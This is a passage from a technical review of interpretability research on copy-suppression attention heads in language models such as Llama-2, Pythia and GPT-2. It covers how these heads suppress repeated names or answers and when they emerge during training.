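In the 2024 version of their paper, McDougall and colleagues added Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. As with the smaller models, they measured how attention to a predicted word in the context changed that word's logit. The clearest copy-suppressing heads were L26H28 in the 7B model and L30H24 in the 13B model, though both had much smaller direct effects than the strongest heads in smaller models. Some heads suppressed copying in ordinary text but not on repeated random tokens.

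On IOI sentences, the heads' direct effects were even smaller, and the heads didn't divide into one group that supported the right name and another that opposed it.

McDougall and colleagues suggest that models with more heads divide the same behaviour among more of them, so each head does less of it. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, Llama-2 7B has 1,024 and Llama-2 13B has 1,600. They also suggest that Llama-2 does the IOI task in a qualitatively different way, perhaps without attending directly to the right name.

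Measuring the direct effects of single heads isn't enough to settle either point. If suppression is spread across many heads, each head's effect shrinks but the total stays the same. In Pythia, however, Gupta and colleagues measured a total that was a much smaller share of the logit difference in the largest model. Unless they missed many weak heads, spreading doesn't fully explain the smaller share.

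In the IOI task, many heads that attend to the name could still each contribute a little and together produce the answer. A head that works by influencing later heads would also have little direct effect on the logits. Path patching could test both possibilities, but the Llama-2 results rely on direct logit attribution.

### Avoiding repeated answers in newer models

Suppressing words from the context is useful when a model has to write a list without repeating itself. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, studied this in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They asked the models for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor, and kept only the cases where all three answers were correct. For Llama-3, this left 122 of 168 countries but only 261 of 2,077 artists.

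The researchers considered two ways the models might avoid repeating answers. Some heads could steer other heads away from answers already given, as S-inhibition heads do with names. Or the model could promote every answer it has learned and then suppress those already given.

The evidence favoured the second. Yan and Jia applied direct logit attribution to each attention layer and MLP. From the middle layers onwards, the MLPs raised the logits of all three answers, including those already in the list. From layer 28 of 32, both attention and the MLPs lowered the logits of the earlier answers.

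Splitting each attention layer's output by the tokens it read showed where this suppression came from. Attention to an earlier answer lowered that answer's own logit. Blocking attention from the last position to the earlier answers, and measuring how the MLPs' outputs changed, showed that the MLPs amplify the suppression.

This closely resembles copy suppression, whose definition also covers early predictions that come from memory instead of copying. However, the measurements combine all the heads in a layer, so they don't identify a counterpart to L10H7. They also don't show that the prediction causes the attention to the earlier answer.

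Suppression seems less important for negation. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) tested whether attention in the middle layers suppresses the answer that a prompt rules out. In more than 30% of examples, a language model annotator found words related to that answer among the most suppressed tokens. When the prompt ruled out "Europe", for example, these included "Europeans" and "european", much as L10H7 suppresses different forms of a word. But attention more often promoted the right concept than suppressed the wrong one.

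### Pythia models that first prefer the wrong name

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) studied how suppression develops by testing Pythia models on IOI sentences throughout training. Each Pythia model has 154 public checkpoints, or copies saved during training. The paper compared the logits of the two names in each sentence, so random guessing would be right half the time.

Early in training, the models did worse than guessing because they preferred the repeated name.

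| | 160M | 410M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training step with the lowest accuracy | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy at that step | 31.7% | 29.3% | 36.3% |
| Logit difference at that step | −0.75 | −0.70 | −0.54 |
| Logit difference at the end of training | 3.79 | 3.09 | 3.23 |

The 160M model's loss on ordinary text fell steadily from 3.73 to 2.68 between steps 1,000 and 10,000, so the low point in accuracy isn't a general failure of training. Accuracy also fell below chance in nine other 160M models, trained with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights, and their lowest accuracies averaged 27.7%. The drop remained when Dahiya and Blondin changed the names and sentences.

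The models gave the repeated name little probability, though. At its low point, the 160M model gave the repeated name an average probability of 2.4% and the right name 1.2%. On almost 99% of the prompts, its top prediction was neither name.

### Copying heads do harm early in training

To find out what caused the wrong preference, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of each head in turn. They selected the heads whose replacement made the right name more probable and increased its lead over both the repeated name and an unrelated one. They found 21 such heads out of 144 in the 160M model, 17 of 384 in the 410M model and 22 of 128 in the 1B model.

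They then tested each set on new names and sentences. At the last word, they replaced the heads' outputs with averages from sentences in which no name repeats. This raised the logit difference by 0.80, 0.29 and 0.38 in the three models. In the 160M model, the gain is about as large as the model's entire preference for the wrong name, although the two figures come from different prompts. In the larger models, these heads account for only part of the preference.

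These results show that the heads do harm but not that they copy. To test for copying, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the information the heads read from the first mention of the repeated name with information from a sentence that had the other name in that position. They left the second mention unchanged. In the 160M model, the original name's logit fell by 2.03 and the substituted name's rose by 2.26, so the heads were copying whichever name they read.

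As a control, they built 200 other sets of heads with similar attention patterns and output sizes. Replacing these sets in the 160M model changed the logit difference by −0.02 to +0.06, compared with +1.09 for the copying heads on the same prompts. But in another 160M model that they trained themselves, the best control set almost matched the copying heads.

They also tested whether the models give a name an extra boost because it repeats. If z₁₁ is a name's logit when it fills both subject positions, z₁₀ and z₀₁ are its logits when it fills only the first or second, and z₀₀ is its logit when it fills neither, the boost would be

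I = z₁₁ − z₁₀ − z₀₁ + z₀₀.

The value was negative in every model (−1.05 for the released 160M model), which means that two mentions raise the logit by less than the sum of their separate effects. The early preference for the repeated name therefore doesn't require a mechanism that detects the repetition and raises the logit further.

Later in training, replacing the copying heads no longer gave a consistent improvement, and in the released 160M model they eventually became useful.

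### The suppressing head becomes active later

Dahiya and Blondin also looked for the head that most helped each fully trained model. They replaced each head's output with its average and chose the head whose replacement reduced the logit difference most. This was L8H9 in the 160M model, L12H12 in the 410M model and L11H0 in the 1B model.

All three heads attend from the last word to the second mention of the repeated name, which is the wrong answer, and directly lower its logit. L10H7 and L11H10 in GPT-2 Small instead attend to the right answer and directly lower its logit, so they have the opposite effect on the logit difference.

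They then followed each head back through training. For the 160M model, the table shows L8H9's attention to the second mention and the projection of its output onto the repeated name's unembedding direction.

| Training step | Attention | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.047 | −0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.021 | −0.016 |
| 2,000 (lowest accuracy) | 0.0088 | −0.034 |
| 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.34 |
| 5,000 | 0.692 | −4.59 |
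| 143,000 (end) | 0.934 | −6.22 |

The head was almost inactive when the model did worst and became active within the next 1,000 steps. Its attention developed before its full output did. Dividing the projection by the attention gives about −1.6 at step 3,000, −6.6 at step 5,000 and −6.7 at the end. If most of the output comes from the second mention, the head had learned where to attend by step 3,000 but learned to suppress the name strongly only later.

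Information in the residual stream at the second mention also hurt the model at first, but the model later relied on it. At the low point, replacing the residual stream there in the early layers of the 160M model raised the logit difference by 0.95. At the end of training, the same replacement lowered it by 4.12. Replacing it with random vectors of the same size had almost the same effects, so the effects came from losing the original information rather than from adding a different name.

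### Direct and causal measures of the same heads

The attention and the projection describe what a head is doing, but they don't show how much the model depends on it. To measure this dependence, Dahiya and Blondin used the replacement experiment and also moved each head's final weights into the model at its low point.

| | 160M, L8H9 | 410M, L12H12 | 1B, L11H0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention at the low point | 0.0088 | 0.062 | 0.014 |
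| Attention at the end | 0.934 | 0.336 | 0.527 |
| Projection at the low point | −0.034 | −0.005 | −0.025 |
| Projection at the end | −6.22 | −2.10 | −7.27 |
| Fall in logit difference when replaced at the end | 2.66 | 1.76 | 1.59 |
| Share of the gap closed by the final weights | 35.3% | 67.9% | 40.5% |

Every measure shows that each head is active at the end, but the ranking of the heads depends on the measure. L11H0 has the largest final projection and the smallest replacement effect. L12H12 has the smallest final projection, yet its weights close the largest share of the gap.

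There are several reasons not to expect a match. The projection concerns only the repeated name, and its scale isn't comparable between models with different residual streams. After a replacement, other heads can make up for some of the loss. Replacing a head's output with its average also leaves that average in place. Dahiya and Blondin chose each head for its large replacement effect, so that effect may be slightly inflated.

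The effect measured by replacement also includes anything the head does by steering later heads. This indirect effect could be large for L8H9, because the head resembles GPT-2 Small's S-inhibition heads, which also attend from the last word to the second mention and are in layers 7 and 8 of a 12-layer model. The large negative projection shows that L8H9 writes against the repeated name, but some of its 2.66 effect could come from steering heads in the last three layers towards the right name.

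A further experiment suggests that the heads respond at least partly to the repetition. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the first MLP's output with its output on a sentence without a repeated name, L8H9's attention to the second mention fell from 0.93 to 0.68. None of this drop came through the direct path from the MLP to the head, so other components must carry the effect. The experiment isn't evidence for copy suppression in the strict sense, in which the head attends to the repeated name because the model is predicting it.

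None of the three models depends entirely on its suppressing head. After the replacement, accuracy was still 78% in the 160M model, 90% in the 410M model and 99% in the 1B model.

### Giving an early model the mature head

Moving a head's final weights into an early checkpoint tests whether what the head learned is enough to change the model's answers. Dahiya and Blondin replaced only that head's query, key, value and output weights and let the early model compute everything else. They measured the result as

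share of gap closed = (L_transplant − L_low) / (L_end − L_low),

where each L is a logit difference. In the 160M model, the transplant raised the logit difference from −0.753 to +0.849, and the final value was 3.790, so it closed 1.602/4.543, or 35.3%, of the gap. Accuracy rose from 31.7% to 68.7%. The other two models also changed from preferring the wrong name to preferring the right one, with accuracies of 89.3% and 81.0%.

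Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads together closed only −4.7%, 10.7% and 5.9% of the gap in the three models. In the 410M model, adding the weights of eight heads that write the right name raised the share of the gap closed from 67.9% to 88.1%. Recovery therefore depends on both promoting the right name and lowering the wrong one.

The early head differed from the final one in more than strength. When Dahiya and Blondin multiplied its output by 16 in the 160M model, the logit difference rose only from −0.753 to −0.535. This makes sense because the head gave the second mention less than 1% of its attention, so there was little useful output to amplify.

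The transplant also shows that the early model already contained much of the information the mature head needs, so missing inputs can't fully explain why the head was idle.

### The same order in other models and tasks

Dahiya and Blondin found a similar order in two Stanford GPT-2 models. At step 1,500, both models preferred the repeated name, and replacing the head that would later matter most changed the logit difference by about −0.002. At the end of training, replacing it reduced the logit difference by 1.93 in one model and 1.51 in the other.

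The important heads were L10H10 in the first model and L10H7 in the second. This L10H7 is a different head from L10H7 in OpenAI's GPT-2 Small, because the models were trained separately and a head's number doesn't indicate its function. The evidence that these heads suppress the repeated name is weaker than in Pythia, because replacing a strong name mover would have a similar effect.

Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-12B also fell below chance, with accuracies of 32.3% and 42.0% at step 2,000. In these models and in OLMo-1B, the information at the second mention changed from harmful to helpful during training. OLMo-1B's effect was only +0.04 early in training, compared with −5.14 at the end. These experiments didn't trace the change to particular copying and suppressing heads.

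A factual task gave a closer match. The prompt states the capitals of two countries and then asks again for the first, so the model may wrongly answer with the second. Accuracy was 56.7% at step 512, fell to 8.3% at step 3,000 and ended at 91.7%. One head suppresses the wrong capital in the final model. It had almost no effect during the dip in accuracy, but replacing it at the end of training reduced the score from 1.97 to 0.64. In subject–verb agreement, by contrast, the corresponding intervention had a small positive effect throughout training.

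### Suppression as a response to naive copying

McDougall and colleagues proposed testing the theory that negative heads form to correct naive copying by checking whether these heads appear at the same time as copying during training. In Pythia, copying came first. In the 160M model that Dahiya and Blondin trained themselves, which has more frequent checkpoints, the copying heads were first clearly harmful at step 1,800, and a set of suppressing heads was first clearly helpful at step 6,000.

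This order fits the theory, since suppression has little use until there is a wrong prediction to suppress. The transplant results also fit, because the early model could already use a suppressing head but hadn't learned one. The results fit less well with the idea that suppression forms to restrain nearly certain predictions, because the repeated name had a probability of only 2.4% at the low point. However, the models trained on ordinary text, where copied words might have had much higher probabilities.

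The order doesn't prove that copying caused suppression. Dahiya and Blondin also trained two small models on ordinary web text alone. The second mention pushed them towards the wrong name at 110 of the 111 checkpoints tested, but neither model developed a strong preference for the right name. Harmful copying may therefore not be enough to produce effective suppression, although these models may have been too small or trained too briefly.

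The balance of the training data could explain the order instead. In another experiment, Dahiya and Blondin trained tiny models on sequences of three symbols. The right answer was the last symbol, except in the 2% to 10% of examples where the last symbol repeated the first and the answer was the middle one. All ten models fell below chance on these exceptions at some point. So a common copying rule and a rarer exception can produce the dip, but the experiment doesn't show whether the models solved the exceptions by suppression.

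The small list-sorting model complicates the picture further because its copy-suppressing head can't respond to the copying head's output. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* also found that it was hard to train the model to replace copy suppression with another way of dividing the work between heads. The model with copy suppression had a lower local learning coefficient, a measure of a network's complexity, than one whose heads each handled part of the vocabulary. Suppression might therefore form partly because it is a simple and stable solution.

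Tracing a mature head back through training can also miss heads that mattered only early on. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) searched for induction heads separately at each checkpoint and found that the first set overlapped with the final one by only about a third. One of the two strongest early induction heads in its Pythia model later lost almost all of its selectivity. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) found that early in Pythia-1B's training, L15H7 carries most of the information about whether a subject is singular or plural, but L13H7 does so later. A different head could have suppressed the repeated name before L8H9 did, though not strongly enough to prevent the dip.

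Scoring every head at every checkpoint would help. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) scores heads with McDougall and colleagues' copy suppression-preserving ablation. But many other late heads in GPT-2 Small also score well, so a high score alone wouldn't identify a copy suppression head.

Dahiya and Blondin do not explain why copying develops first. They suggest changing the training data, or intervening during training to alter how copying develops, and then measuring the effect on suppression. If suppression is a response to copying, delaying the copying heads should delay the suppressing heads too. Their results come from IOI sentences, so it is unclear whether L8H9 also suppresses copied words in ordinary text, as GPT-2 Small's L10H7 does.
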